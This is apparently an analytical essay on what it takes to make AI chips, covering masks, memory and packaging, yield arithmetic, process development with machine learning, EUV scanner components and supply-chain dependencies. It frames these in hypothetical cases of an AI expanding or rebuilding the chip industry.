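The fab needs a full set of masks before the first exposure. The foundry checks the customer's design against its manufacturing rules, adjusts the shapes to suit its tools and sends the result to a mask maker, according to Muldavin (2021) of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries.

The mask pattern needs adjusting because the printed features are smaller than the wavelength of DUV light. Light spreads as it passes through such small openings, so corners print rounded, lines come out too short, and a line's width depends on what lies beside it. In optical proximity correction, software distorts the mask pattern in the opposite direction so that the errors roughly cancel on the wafer.

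A DUV mask is a plate of fused quartz with a patterned film, traditionally chromium. The mask maker coats the film with resist, draws the pattern in the resist with electron beams at four times its size on the wafer, and etches the pattern into the film. A modern mask has so many tiny shapes that writing one can take most of a day. Glass absorbs EUV light, so an EUV mask is a mirror of about 40 alternating pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, with the pattern in an absorbing film on top.

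Mask makers inspect every mask and repair the flaws they find, because any flaw that prints will appear in every exposure. Changing a wrong setting on an etcher takes minutes, but fixing a mistake in the circuit design may require new masks, which adds weeks before the fab can try again.

### Memory, packaging and testing

AI processors spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory. Ordinary memory is too slow for them, so they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of DRAM chips. DRAM stores each bit as electric charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip has to rewrite every bit many times a second. To fit billions of capacitors on a chip, memory makers build them vertically, in holes dozens of times deeper than they are wide. A processor fab would need different tools and recipes to do this. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM.

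The memory maker grinds the DRAM chips thinner than a sheet of paper and stacks eight or more of them on a base chip. Copper-filled holes carry signals through the stack. An HBM3E stack, the type in many current accelerators, has 1,024 data connections, while an ordinary memory module has 64. Stacking also causes losses. If each of 12 chips joins the stack successfully 99 per cent of the time, about 89 per cent of stacks work (0.99¹²).

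When the processor wafers are finished, a machine presses fine probes onto the metal pads of each chip and runs electrical tests. *A Novel Out-of-Control Action Plan (OCAP) for Optimizing Efficiency and Quality* describes this step as crucial to quality control. A laser or a saw then cuts the wafer into separate chips, and the packaging plant discards those that failed the tests.

CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging method for AI processors, places the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on an interposer. This is a thin slab, often of silicon, with wiring far finer than a circuit board can hold. The interposer sits on a larger substrate, which connects it to the circuit board. Another method, SoIC, bonds chips directly on top of one another. TSMC runs 11 advanced packaging plants in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware, which considers packaging as important as wafer fabrication for these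 products.

Testing before assembly matters more as packages hold more chips. If a plant built a package from two processor chips and eight memory stacks without testing them first, and each part had a 90 per cent chance of working, only 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of the packages would work, and each failure would waste several good parts. After assembly, the plant tests the whole package, often at high temperature and voltage, so that weak parts fail there and not in a data centre. Assembly and testing can add six weeks, which brings the industry association's total to as much as 26 weeks from blank wafer to finished chip.

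### The arithmetic of yield

Suppose a chip must survive N steps, each of which spares it with probability p, and that failures are independent. The yield is then

Y = p^N

If a chip goes through 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of chips survive. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, only about 37 per cent do. If there are 5,000 steps, a success rate of 99.99 per cent per step gives a yield of 61 per cent, and a yield of 90 per cent requires about 99.998 per cent per step.

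This formula ignores the size of the chip, and a large chip is a larger target for dust. Let A be the chip's area and D the density of killer defects, meaning those that stop a circuit working. The average number on a chip is A × D. If they land at random, the number on any one chip follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of having none is

Y = exp(−A D)

AI processors are about as large as chips can get. A scanner can usually print at most 26 by 33 mm in one exposure, or about 8.6 square centimetres. For a chip of 8 square centimetres, the yield is about 45 per cent in a fab with a defect density D of 0.1 per square centimetre, and about 2 per cent in a fab where D is 0.5. Roughly 65 such chips fit on a 300 mm wafer, so the first fab gets about 29 good chips per wafer and the second gets about one. A chip of 1 square centimetre would still yield about 61 per cent in the second fab.

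The two formulas agree if each step adds its own share of the defects. For 1,000 steps to add up to 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the average step can add only 0.0001. A wafer covers about 707 square centimetres, so the average step can leave only one killer defect per 14 wafers.

The Poisson formula is too gloomy about large chips, because real defects tend to cluster. A scratch may put twenty defects on one chip, which it could only kill once. A common correction is

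Y = (1 + A D / α)^(−α)

where a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2, the 8 square centimetre chip yields 51 per cent at the lower defect density and 11 per cent at the higher one.

Redundancy helps far more. An AI processor consists mostly of copies of the same computing block, and its designers include more copies than it needs. Nvidia's H100 has 144 such blocks, of which the main version uses 132. Suppose blocks like these fill 80 per cent of an 8 square centimetre chip, any 12 of them can fail, and the rest of the chip must have no defects. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, an average of 3.2 defects land on the blocks, and more than 12 almost never do. The yield therefore depends almost entirely on the other 1.6 square centimetres. Under the same Poisson assumption, that area has no defects in exp(−1.6 × 0.5), or 45 per cent, of chips. Without redundancy, the yield would be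 2 per cent. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, redundancy raises the yield from 45 to 85 per cent.

Manufacturers can sell chips with too many broken blocks for the best model as a cheaper model. Memory chips have spare rows and columns to replace defective ones. Cerebras, an American company, takes defect tolerance further and makes a single processor from most of a wafer. By the simple formula, practically none of these processors would work, but their wiring routes around the bad cores.

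Redundancy can't make up for a mistake that gives every transistor on a wafer a gate of the wrong thickness. Mistakes like that are the main problem when a process is new, and an AI starting with untried equipment would face them first. After fixing them, it might tolerate a yield that would bankrupt a company, if it could spare the wafers and the tool time.

### How engineers raise yield

Engineers start by running wafers and finding out where the chips fail. Inspection tools photograph neighbouring chips, which should be identical, and flag any differences. The final electrical test produces a map of the dead chips. A ring of failures near the wafer's edge may point to uneven etching or polishing. A straight line suggests a scratch from handling, and a failure at the same spot in every exposure suggests a defect in the mask. Engineers also compare the wafers' processing histories. If most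 of the bad wafers went through one of six similar etchers, they check that etcher. To see a fault, they may slice through a single transistor with a beam of ions and examine it in an electron microscope. Then they change a setting, a part or a material, and run more wafers.

At advanced nodes, the records for a lot of 25 wafers can reach 300 to 800 gigabytes if the fab keeps everything, according to *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture*. Fabs used to keep only samples or averages. Analyzing the full records is an obvious use for AI, which can read all of them.

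But a fab still has to make wafers to generate the records. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports TSMC's comparison of defect density across its recent nodes, from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after. Defect density falls sharply as production grows, though TSMC gives only relative values. TSMC attributes faster learning mainly to higher volume and a wider variety of products, because more wafers and more kinds of circuit expose more problems. This favours the expansion case, where many fabs can share what they learn, over the bare-ground case, where a single small fab would produce few wafers to learn from.

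### The time floor

Some problems only come to light after engineers have fixed others. If a break in the first level of wiring stops a circuit from working, nobody can tell from its output whether the second level is sound. When each round of changes depends on the results of the one before, the total time is

T = n × (c + a)

where n is the number of rounds, c is the time to make a wafer and a is the time to analyse it and decide what to change. Suppose a process needs six rounds, a wafer takes 120 days, and engineers take ten days to analyse each result. They need 780 days. An AI that did all the analysis instantly would need 720, a saving of only 8 per cent. So a much faster thinker gains very little here, unless it can also shorten c or reduce n.

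AI can probably learn from unfinished wafers and from wafers that overlap in time, because engineers already do. Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* estimates that a new design now takes about a year to reach a commercial yield at advanced nodes, compared with three to six months at mature ones. Only three full rounds of 120 days fit in a year, so engineers must be learning a great deal from unfinished or overlapping wafers.

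Fabs use short loops, which are experiments that run only the steps under study. To improve one level of wiring, a fab can build it on a plain wafer without transistors and measure it within days. Rapidus had results from its first 2 nm transistors 12 days after its first lot of wafers entered the fab, according to Converge Digest. The wafers probably carried little of the usual wiring, given how quickly the results came. The results showed that the transistors switched, but not that billions of them would work on one chip.

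Engineers learn more from each wafer by including test structures. One is a pair of interlocking metal combs that should never touch, so a current between them indicates a short circuit. Another is a long zigzag wire, which has a break if current can't flow from end to end. Engineers also like to begin with large blocks of memory, because they can use the address of a failing bit to locate the fault.

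Parallel experiments reduce the number of rounds. Engineers can divide a lot of 25 wafers into five groups and give each a different etch time, testing in one cycle what might otherwise take five. TSMC is doing this on a much larger scale by starting 2 nm production in five fab buildings within a year, and Tom's Hardware suggests the combined data may speed up learning. Parallel experiments help less when engineers don't yet know what is wrong, since they can only vary what they suspect.

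Fabs can also shorten the cycle. Much of the waiting occurs because furnaces and baths process wafers in batches. Wafers wait for a batch to fill, then wait again for tools that take one at a time. Rapidus processes wafers singly at every step and promises 50 days for a normal 2 nm wafer and 15 for an urgent one, according to van Gerven. In support of this approach, Ishimaru cites a simulation published in 2000, in which single-wafer processing cut cycle time by 40 per cent, or by 60 per cent with smaller lots. The simulation's author, Atsuyoshi Koike, now runs Rapidus. The drawbacks are more expensive equipment and fewer wafers per hour from some tools, according to Tom's Hardware.

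If Rapidus does achieve 15 days, six rounds would take 150 days with human analysts and 90 days with instant analysis. The AI's speed would save 40 per cent of the time.

If the plant is intact, much of this learning is already done. The AI would inherit working recipes, but would have to maintain them as parts wear out and materials vary. An AI that had built its own tools from raw materials would have to find new recipes for nearly every step, because a recipe depends on the machine that runs it.

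### Machine learning in process development

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), from the toolmaker Lam Research, is the most careful comparison of people and algorithms. Players competed on a simulated etcher to find a recipe, a set of values for settings such as pressure, power and gas flows, that would etch a deep, narrow hole of the right shape. Each recipe they tried cost $1,000, plus $1,000 per batch of recipes, which is close to real prices. A random recipe had a 0.003 per cent chance of success.

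The best of six professional engineers reached the target for $105,000. Three Bayesian optimisation algorithms, which fit a statistical model to past results and use it to choose the next trial, made 100 attempts each, and only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the engineer. The researchers let one failing attempt continue, and it succeeded at $739,000. When the engineer started and an algorithm finished, the median cost fell to $52,000 with the best algorithm and handover point. An earlier handover gave the algorithm too little data, while a later one wasted money on trials that the algorithm would have chosen better than the engineer.

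Kanarik and colleagues concluded that human expertise would remain essential "for the foreseeable future", but their evidence supports only a weaker claim. The algorithms they tested began with no knowledge of plasmas and ignored the images of the etched holes. The contest didn't include a current language model, which has at least been trained on the published science. Kanarik and colleagues expect that building such knowledge into the algorithms would let humans hand over to them earlier. They also expect algorithms to do best where a process only needs retuning, as when a fab moves a recipe to another tool. Much of the work in the expansion and intact-plant cases would be of this kind.

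*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) reports that a later method needs less help and finds correct recipes more efficiently than either Lam's hybrid approach or engineers.

*Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) reports a test on real product wafers in which an algorithm controlled 11 settings on a laser that cuts wafers into chips. Supervised only by a technician, the algorithm found settings that met every requirement, a task that typically takes an expert weeks. Its settings allowed the laser to cut 3.25 wafers an hour, compared with 3.01 for the expert's, and the chips were of comparable strength. An engineer who started from the algorithm's solution then reached 4.03 wafers an hour. Dicing is a favourable case, though, because the result of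 a cut is visible almost at once. An engineer who changes an early implant may have to wait months to see the effect on the finished device.

Simulation could remove some of that wait if it were accurate enough. A simulation that engineers keep matched to a real process is usually called a digital twin. *PRISM* (2026) trained several to predict how patterns for optical chips would come out on the wafer. For electron-beam lithography, the predicted and actual shapes overlapped by about 99.8 per cent or more. DUV lithography was much harder, and some of the models became unreliable on masks that the software had already corrected, which are the ones a fab would want to try. Data is often scarce as well. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) modelled a light-sensing transistor from about fourteen production runs. In packaging, the adoption of digital twins is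 still at an early stage, according to the review *Toward Digital Twins in 3D IC Packaging* (2026).

Researchers are now using language models for this work too. *VPEvolve* (2026) gives a language model the process manuals, tools for analysing a chip's layout, and commercial software for optical proximity correction. The model edits the correction recipe, receives the remaining errors and revises the recipe, with up to ten attempts per case. It can add a new rule for a troublesome shape, whereas ordinary optimisation only adjusts existing settings. The test cases come from a 45 nm design kit. All the feedback comes from software, so the experiment avoids the wait for wafers but can't show where the software's predictions about them are wrong.

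Chipmakers report gains from using AI in production but give few details. TSMC said at its 2026 technology symposium that AI-assisted comparison of machine settings had cut more than 20 per cent from the time needed to validate new tools and bring them to high-volume production. Rapidus plans to go further by feeding data from every wafer into AI models that help tune the process. It aims to begin mass production in 2027 but has not yet published a yield, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*.

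## What does it take to build the machines in a fab?

Chipmakers buy their tools from specialised companies. The most complicated tool is the EUV scanner, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only ASML sells one, although China is trying to build its own. People who doubt that an AI could rebuild the chip industry often give this machine as their main example.

### Wavelength and resolution

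In a dense pattern of equal lines and gaps, the narrowest line a scanner can print in one exposure is about

R = k₁ λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light converges on each point of the wafer. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the resist and the angles at which light strikes the mask. For a pattern like this, k₁ can't go below 0.25, and good fabs get close to 0.3. With k₁ = 0.3, the formula gives:

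| Light | Wavelength | NA | Narrowest line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury lamp | 365 nm | 0.65 | 168 nm |
| Krypton fluoride laser | 248 nm | 0.93 | 80 nm |
| Argon fluoride laser, dry | 193 nm | 0.93 | 62 nm |
| Argon fluoride laser, immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| EUV, high-NA | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

An immersion scanner keeps a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets the numerical aperture exceed 1, the limit in air. EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the 193 nm light used in immersion scanners, but it prints lines only 3.5 times narrower because EUV mirrors collect a much narrower cone of light than an immersion lens does.

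ASML's newest scanners, the high-NA type, have larger mirrors to widen the cone of light. A wider cone also reduces the depth over which the image stays sharp. This depth is proportional to λ / NA², so it shrinks by a factor of 2.8 when the NA rises from 0.33 to 0.55, and the fab has to keep its wafers flatter.

Even on advanced chips, many layers don't need EUV. DUV scanners print most layers in microchips, according to the *Strategic report* in ASML's annual report for 2025. The lasers in these scanners come from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. ASML's main rivals in DUV scanners are Canon and Nikon.

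### Light from tin

No ordinary laser or lamp produces enough light at 13.5 nm, so an EUV scanner gets it from hot tin. A generator supplied by ASML fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second across a vacuum chamber. Each droplet is about 30 micrometres wide. At a typical speed of 80 metres a second, the droplets are 1.6 mm apart.

A carbon dioxide laser from the German company TRUMPF hits each tin droplet twice. A weak first pulse flattens the droplet into a disc, which gives the second pulse a larger target. The second pulse turns it into a plasma at more than 200,000 °C that gives off EUV light. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it into the scanner. A droplet moves 5 micrometres, a sixth of its width, in about 60 billionths of a second. The laser therefore has to time its pulses to roughly that accuracy, 50,000 times a second, for months.

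The laser starts with a pulse of only a few watts of average power. Five amplifiers in series then strengthen it more than 10,000 times, to up to 40 kilowatts, according to TRUMPF's *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin*. The amplifiers are based on continuous carbon dioxide lasers, which factories have long used to cut metal. *EUV complexity*, a captioned photograph from TRUMPF, lists "the EUV system" at about 17 tonnes, with more than 457,000 parts. Those figures must describe the laser alone, because a whole scanner weighs well over 100 tonnes.

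Only about 600 of the 40,000 watts come out as usable EUV light. ASML has demonstrated 1,000 watts of EUV light and expects to have this output ready for mass production by 2030. A scanner could then expose 330 wafers an hour, 50 per cent more than today, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*.

The exploding tin would soon coat the collecting mirror, so hydrogen flows through the chamber and carries much of it away as a gas.

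### Mirrors

Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the scanner has to use mirrors in a vacuum, according to ZEISS, the German company that makes the mirrors. A plain polished surface would reflect almost none of the light at the angles required, so ZEISS coats each mirror with the same alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon as an EUV mask. Each pair of layers reflects a little of the light. The pairs are about 7 nm thick, or half a wavelength, so light that goes one pair deeper travels one extra wavelength down and back, and the reflections reinforce one another. With enough pairs, the mirror reflects about 70 per cent of the light. High-NA mirrors have more than 100 layers, each a few atoms thick.

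The light reflects about eleven times between the plasma and the wafer, counting the mask as a mirror. The share that arrives is

0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02

or 2 per cent. If each mirror reflected 65 per cent, only 0.9 per cent would arrive. A manufacturer with slightly worse coatings could still print the same patterns, but at less than half the speed. An AI that needed only a few chips might accept that.

Errors in a mirror's shape do more harm, because they blur the image. By a standard rule in optics, an image stays sharp if the light waves that form it are out of step by no more than about a fourteenth of a wavelength on average. A bump of height h on a mirror changes the light's path by 2h. The projection optics, which carry the image from the mask to the wafer, have six mirrors. If their errors are independent, they add up as the square root of six, so

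√6 × 2h ≤ 13.5 nm / 14

which gives h ≤ 0.2 nm, about the width of an atom. With 193 nm light, the same six mirrors could have errors of 2.8 nm.

ZEISS works to tenths of a nanometre. It says that if one of its mirrors were the size of Germany, the largest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre high. The surface also has to be smooth on a much finer scale, or it will scatter the light. *High NA EUV optics preparing lithography for the next big step* (Graeupner, 2021) reports that a high-NA mirror had an average roughness below 0.061 nm at every spot ZEISS sampled. This can be less than the width of an atom because each measurement averages over many atoms.

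The mirrors also have to hold still. ZEISS controls their tilt to within a billionth of a radian, according to Bihr (2022). Tilting a mirror one metre from the wafer by that much would shift the image by 2 nm.

### Vacuum, stages and alignment

Pumps, many of them from the British company Edwards, keep the inside of the scanner at a pressure tens of thousands of times lower than the air outside. Most of the remaining gas is hydrogen. Water and oil vapour must be kept at far lower levels, because EUV light breaks them up, which leaves oxide or carbon on the mirrors. So every motor, cable and glue in the chamber must give off almost no vapour.

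ASML designs the wafer stage, a moving table that holds the wafer and floats on magnetic fields. During an exposure, the wafer and the mask move in sync past a narrow strip of light. In a standard EUV scanner, the mask moves four times as fast as the wafer because the scanner prints the mask's pattern at one-quarter scale. At 220 wafers an hour, the scanner has 16 seconds to make about 100 exposures on each wafer. The wafer and mask stages have to accelerate very rapidly and then follow their paths to within about a nanometre.

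The scanner uses small gratings that earlier steps left on the wafer to line up each new pattern with the layers beneath it. Sensors locate these gratings by how they scatter light. The scanner has two wafer stages, so its sensors can map the next wafer while it exposes the current one. The best machines align each new layer with the last to within about a nanometre.

At this scale, a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree "may have huge implications", according to ASML's *Financial performance*. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree, so that change would widen a 300 mm wafer by 0.8 nm, nearly the whole alignment allowance.

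A DUV immersion scanner needs much the same stages and sensors as an EUV scanner, because its layers have to line up with the EUV layers on the same chip. A manufacturer that gave up EUV would no longer need its tin light source and mirrors, but would still need the same precise alignment unless it also made chips with larger features.

### ASML's output and suppliers

ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV scanners in 2025, four of them high-NA, up from 44 in 2024. Some online discussions of AI and chipmaking mistake a quarterly figure for an annual one, which makes ASML's output look about a quarter of its actual size. The company's results announcement lists quarterly and annual figures side by side, with 94 new lithography machines of all kinds sold in the last quarter of 2025 and 300 in the whole year. The number of EUV scanners shipped in 2025 may differ slightly from 48, because ASML sometimes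 ships a machine before final testing and usually records the sale only when the customer accepts it.

EUV sales came to €11.6 billion in 2025, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, which works out to about €242 million per machine. That average includes the four high-NA scanners, which cost considerably more. ASML told investors that prices rose as the standard model went from 160 to 220 wafers an hour (Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*), so the cost of exposing each wafer rose less than the price of the machine.

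Most estimates put the time from order to delivery at 12 to 18 months, though orders may spend part of that time waiting in a queue. ASML ended 2025 with €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, about 19 months of machine sales at that year's rate.

About 900 of ASML's 5,100 suppliers provide parts and modules for its products, and purchased parts make up roughly 80 per cent of its bill of materials. Many parts, especially in EUV machines, have only one supplier. ASML can build only as many scanners as ZEISS can equip with optics. If ZEISS stopped deliveries for long, ASML writes, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business".

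A part can have a single supplier even if other companies could learn to make it. ASML says EUV parts are so specialised that a second source is often uneconomic, which makes sense when the whole world buys 48 machines a year. If AI-driven demand required ten times as many, a second mirror maker might be profitable, though it would still have to learn how to make the mirrors.

### Other tools

The rest of a fab's tools get less attention, but a fab can't make chips without them.

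| Tool | Main difficulty | Leading makers |
|---|---|---|
| Etcher | Cutting deep, straight holes at the same rate across the wafer | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Deposition chamber | Growing even films a few atoms thick | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International (Netherlands) |
| Ion implanter | Delivering one kind of ion at an exact energy, angle and dose | Applied Materials, Axcelis (US) |
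| Inspection tool | Finding tiny defects quickly enough | KLA (US), Hitachi High-Tech and Lasertec (Japan), ASML |
| Mask writer | Placing billions of shapes within a nanometre or two | IMS Nanofabrication (Austria), NuFlare (Japan) |

In an etcher, the plasma's ions have to arrive almost vertically. In a hole 50 times deeper than it is wide, an ion that enters more than about one degree from vertical hits the wall before it reaches the bottom. The plasma also changes the chamber walls, so the etch rate drifts from wafer to wafer.

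In atomic layer deposition, chemistry sets the thickness of the film, so the machine's valves and pumps can be much less precise than the film itself. A gas reacts with the surface until it has covered every available site, and then the reaction stops. Pumps remove the leftover gas, a second gas reacts with the new layer, and the cycle repeats, adding about a tenth of a nanometre each time. The machine still has to keep the gases pure and separate.

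An implanter accelerates ions with a high voltage and bends the beam with a magnet. Heavier ions bend less, so a slit in the right place lets only the wanted ions through. The principle is a century old. The hard part is keeping a strong beam steady enough to give every part of the wafer the same dose.

Speed is the main problem in inspection. An electron microscope that examines 100 million pixels a second, each 5 nm wide, would take 328 days to cover a whole wafer, which has about 2.8 million billion pixels. ASML's newest inspection tool has 25 beams, which would cut that to 13 days. Fabs therefore inspect only samples. ASML estimates that this tool can reveal problems up to a month and a half sooner than the electrical test at the end of production.

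Mask writers have a similar problem, and IMS addresses it with more than 250,000 electron beams that write at once.

### Where a mirror comes from

A ZEISS mirror starts as a block of special glass. The mirror absorbs about 30 per cent of the light that reaches it, and warms up. In ordinary fused quartz, a patch of mirror 10 cm thick that warmed by a tenth of a degree would swell by 5 nm, 25 times the error allowed in the earlier calculation. The American company Corning makes a glass from silica and titanium dioxide that hardly expands, and its *Ultra-Low Expansion (ULE®) Glass* describes a grade tailored to EUV masks and optics. If the glass expanded by ten parts per billion per degree, the same patch would swell by only 0.1 nm. Another supplier, the German company SCHOTT, makes the glass-ceramic Zerodur, which was used in the first generation of EUV masks and optics, according to Mitra.

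Corning was making this kind of glass for telescopes in the 1960s, decades before anyone sold an EUV scanner. The company makes it by flame hydrolysis (Laser Focus World's *An old material finds a new application*), in which silicon and titanium compounds react in a flame and the oxides fuse into glass. An AI that already distilled silicon tetrachloride to make pure silica could use the same liquid as the silicon compound.

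The silicon and titanium compounds come from chemical plants that sell in bulk, three steps back in the supply chain from one of the world's most precise objects. Titanium tetrachloride is made from mineral sand. It is a common industrial chemical because it is used to make titanium dioxide, a white pigment that paint makers need in large amounts.

The equipment is harder to trace than the materials because its supply chain branches at every step. ZEISS also needs polishing robots, ion sources, coating chambers and measuring instruments, each with its own suppliers. An optical measuring instrument alone needs a laser, a camera and a computer. For high-NA optics, ZEISS and ASML worked with a network of more than 1,200 members. Counting the materials in a mirror therefore greatly understates what it takes to make one.

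### Precision from less precise tools

Long before chips existed, engineers found ways to build precise machines without using even more precise ones. Otherwise, nobody could have made the first precise machine.

One is the three-plate method, which the English engineer Joseph Whitworth popularised in the nineteenth century. It produces a flat surface without a flat surface to copy:

1. Take three roughly flat metal plates, A, B and C.
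2. Coat A with dye and rub it against B. The dye marks the places where they touch.
3. Scrape down those high spots, and repeat until the two plates touch everywhere.
4. Do the same with B and C, then with A and C, and keep going round until every pair fits.

Two plates aren't enough, because A could be a shallow dome and B a matching bowl. A third plate exposes this. Let a, b and c be the heights of the three surfaces above a perfect plane at some point. If each pair fits,

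a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0

and the only solution is a = b = c = 0. A dome can't fit two plates that also fit each other.

Three plates with the same slight twist can still fit in every pairing, because placing one plate face down on another swaps its left and right, so the heights in the equations don't refer to quite the same points. Workers remove the twist by also rotating the plates a quarter turn against each other.

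With patience, workers could use the method to make plates flat to about a micrometre with only a scraper and some dye. The plates can serve as references for straight guideways, and better guideways make better lathes and measuring machines.

The second way is to measure an error and correct for it. Suppose a moving table misses its target by up to 10 micrometres, but its error at each position repeats to within 0.1 micrometres. Engineers can map the errors once and subtract them from every later command, which makes the table a hundred times more accurate without changing any of its parts.

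Making the map requires accurate distance measurements, which a laser interferometer can provide. In the interferometer, light from a moving mirror overlaps with light from a fixed one, and the combined beam brightens and dims once for every half wavelength of movement. For a common red helium-neon laser, that is 316 nm. If the electronics can read a thousandth of a cycle, the instrument detects movements of about 0.3 nm. The wavelength depends on the energy levels of neon atoms, which are the same everywhere, so the length scale doesn't have to be copied from a more accurate instrument.

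An interferometer can also compare the shapes of two surfaces, but it measures their combined error. To find the error in each surface, opticians use Whitworth's method with light instead of dye, testing three surfaces in pairs and solving for each one.

ZEISS repeatedly measures and corrects its mirrors. Robots polish the mirror, then ion beams correct its surface, as Peter Kürz of ZEISS told World of Photonics. The beam stays longer over areas that are too high to remove more material there. In slides, Reimann (2023) treats surface finishing and measurement as a single unit, and Graeupner shows a mirror going through several rounds of both.

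A simple model shows why this works. Suppose each pass removes 80 per cent of the error, and the measurement adds a new error m. If e is the error before a pass, the error after it is

0.2 e + m

If the initial error is 100 nm and the measurement error m is 0.1 nm, five passes reduce the error to 0.16 nm, and it eventually settles at 0.125 nm, even though the ion beam is off by 20 per cent every time. If m were 1 nm, the error would never fall below 1.25 nm, however many passes the manufacturer made. The final accuracy therefore depends mostly on the measurement. ZEISS seems to have focused its effort there. The vacuum instrument that measures high-NA mirrors weighs about 150 tonnes, roughly eight times as much as the finished optics for one scanner.

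### From flat plates to a scanner

These methods answer one version of the argument against bootstrapping, that it takes a scanner to make a scanner. Even in the bare-ground case, an AI could use rough machines to make better ones, and would get some of its references from physics and chemistry.

But these methods only correct errors of shape and position. A scanner also needs pure materials, a clean vacuum and a laser that runs for months, and scraping plates together provides none of these. It needs reliable parts too. If each of the laser's 457,000 parts had a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day, and any failure stopped the machine, it would stop about every two days.

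Progress can also be slow for experts who already have working machines. ASML was already selling EUV scanners when it developed the high-NA type, yet it took almost ten years to deliver one to full specification. Some of that time went into design and analysis, which an AI might speed up a great deal, and some went into building new factories and instruments and repeatedly polishing mirrors.

An AI with ASML's drawings would skip much of the discovery, but the drawings might not be enough. ASML introduced its PAS 5500 scanner in the early 1990s and wants to keep the machines running until at least 2035. To do so, it has had to recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer its own product, partly because experienced engineers are retiring. Newcomers can evidently learn the work, since 52 per cent of ASML's employees have been there for less than five years, but they learn it alongside people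 who already know it, which an AI in the intact-plant case could not do.

That AI would at least inherit the scanners and the instruments for measuring mirrors. About 95 per cent of the machines that ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so it might need only spare parts for a long time. In the bare-ground case, the AI would have to build everything, and it would be foolish to start with EUV. The calculation that gave an allowed mirror error of 0.2 nm for EUV gives more than 5 nm for 365 nm light from a mercury lamp.

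## How far does making chips already require chips?

Nearly every machine in the chip industry now contains chips. Even a scanner that uses a mercury lamp needs electronics to move its stage and time its exposures. An AI with no chips to put in these machines could not rebuild them from their drawings, and would have to find another way to start making chips.

### Loops in the supply chain

Engineers can draw a supply chain as a dependency graph, with a point for each product and an arrow from each product to whatever needs it. Quartz leads to crucibles, crucibles to silicon crystals, and crystals to wafers. Several of the arrows from chips start paths that lead back to chips, because chips are needed for products that are themselves needed to make chips.

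The shortest of these loops is in the fab's tools, which themselves contain chips. In an EUV scanner, processors time the laser pulses and steer the stages, and image sensors help align each layer with the one below. Chip design forms another loop. The designers of Intel's 4004, a processor from 1971, drew its 2,300 transistors by hand. At one transistor a minute, that would take 38 hours, and a chip with a billion transistors would take 1,900 years. Designers can copy repeated blocks, but they still need computers to check the design and correct the masks.

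Power stations, mines and chemical plants also use chips, mostly to save labour and fuel. All three existed before the transistor, so people who lost their chips could go back to older equipment. An AI without people would find that harder, because a robot needs chips even to drive an old truck.

Only a small part of the chip industry's output has to go back into chipmaking. If a fab has 2,000 tools with 1,000 chips in each, and a wafer yields 500 chips, replacing every chip in every tool would take 4,000 wafers. That is less than three days' work for a fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month. Variety is a bigger problem than quantity, because those two million chips would include processors, memory, image sensors and power transistors, and a single fab rarely makes all of these.

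The loops also work at different speeds. A fab uses electricity and helium every hour, but a scanner can last for decades. In the intact-plant case, an AI that couldn't yet make new tools might therefore have years to learn how.

### Measuring the length of a supply chain

Economists can measure a supply chain by following the money. McNerney, Savoie and colleagues (2018), in *How production networks amplify economic growth*, use a quantity called the output multiplier. It traces each dollar that an industry spends back through its suppliers until the dollar reaches a household, for example as wages. The multiplier is the average number of steps this takes. For industry i, it is

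Lᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ Lⱼ

where aⱼᵢ is the share of industry i's spending that goes to industry j. An industry that bought nothing except labour would have a multiplier of 1. McNerney and colleagues compare this to a food chain, with grass at level one, zebras at two and lions at three.

They calculated multipliers for 35 categories of industry in 40 countries. In the United States in 1995, most fell between roughly 1.5 and 4. The numbers are small, even though a wafer alone goes through a thousand steps, because the multiplier counts purchases between industries and ignores the steps inside a factory. The categories are also very broad, and each chain of purchases stops where money is paid as wages.

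According to McNerney and colleagues, long supply chains have an advantage because when a supplier becomes more productive, its customers get cheaper inputs, and so do their customers. From 1995 to 2009, the price of electrical and optical equipment in China fell by about 10 per cent a year, and 6.2 percentage points of that came from cheaper inputs. In the expansion case, where AI helps the existing industry grow, a long chain offers many places to make improvements that add up.

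Spending is a sensible weight for a study of prices, but it is a poor guide to what would stop production. Suppose chipmakers spend 20 per cent of their money on tools, toolmakers spend 5 per cent of theirs on chips, and the rest goes on wages. Then

L(chips) = 1 + 0.2 L(tools)

L(tools) = 1 + 0.05 L(chips)

which gives L(chips) ≈ 1.212. If toolmakers bought no chips at all, it would be 1.2. The loop makes the chain only 1 per cent longer, even if nobody could build a tool without chips.

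A different formula describes what happens when an essential input runs out. If a product needs its inputs in fixed proportions, the most a factory can make is

output = min(x₁/b₁, x₂/b₂, …)

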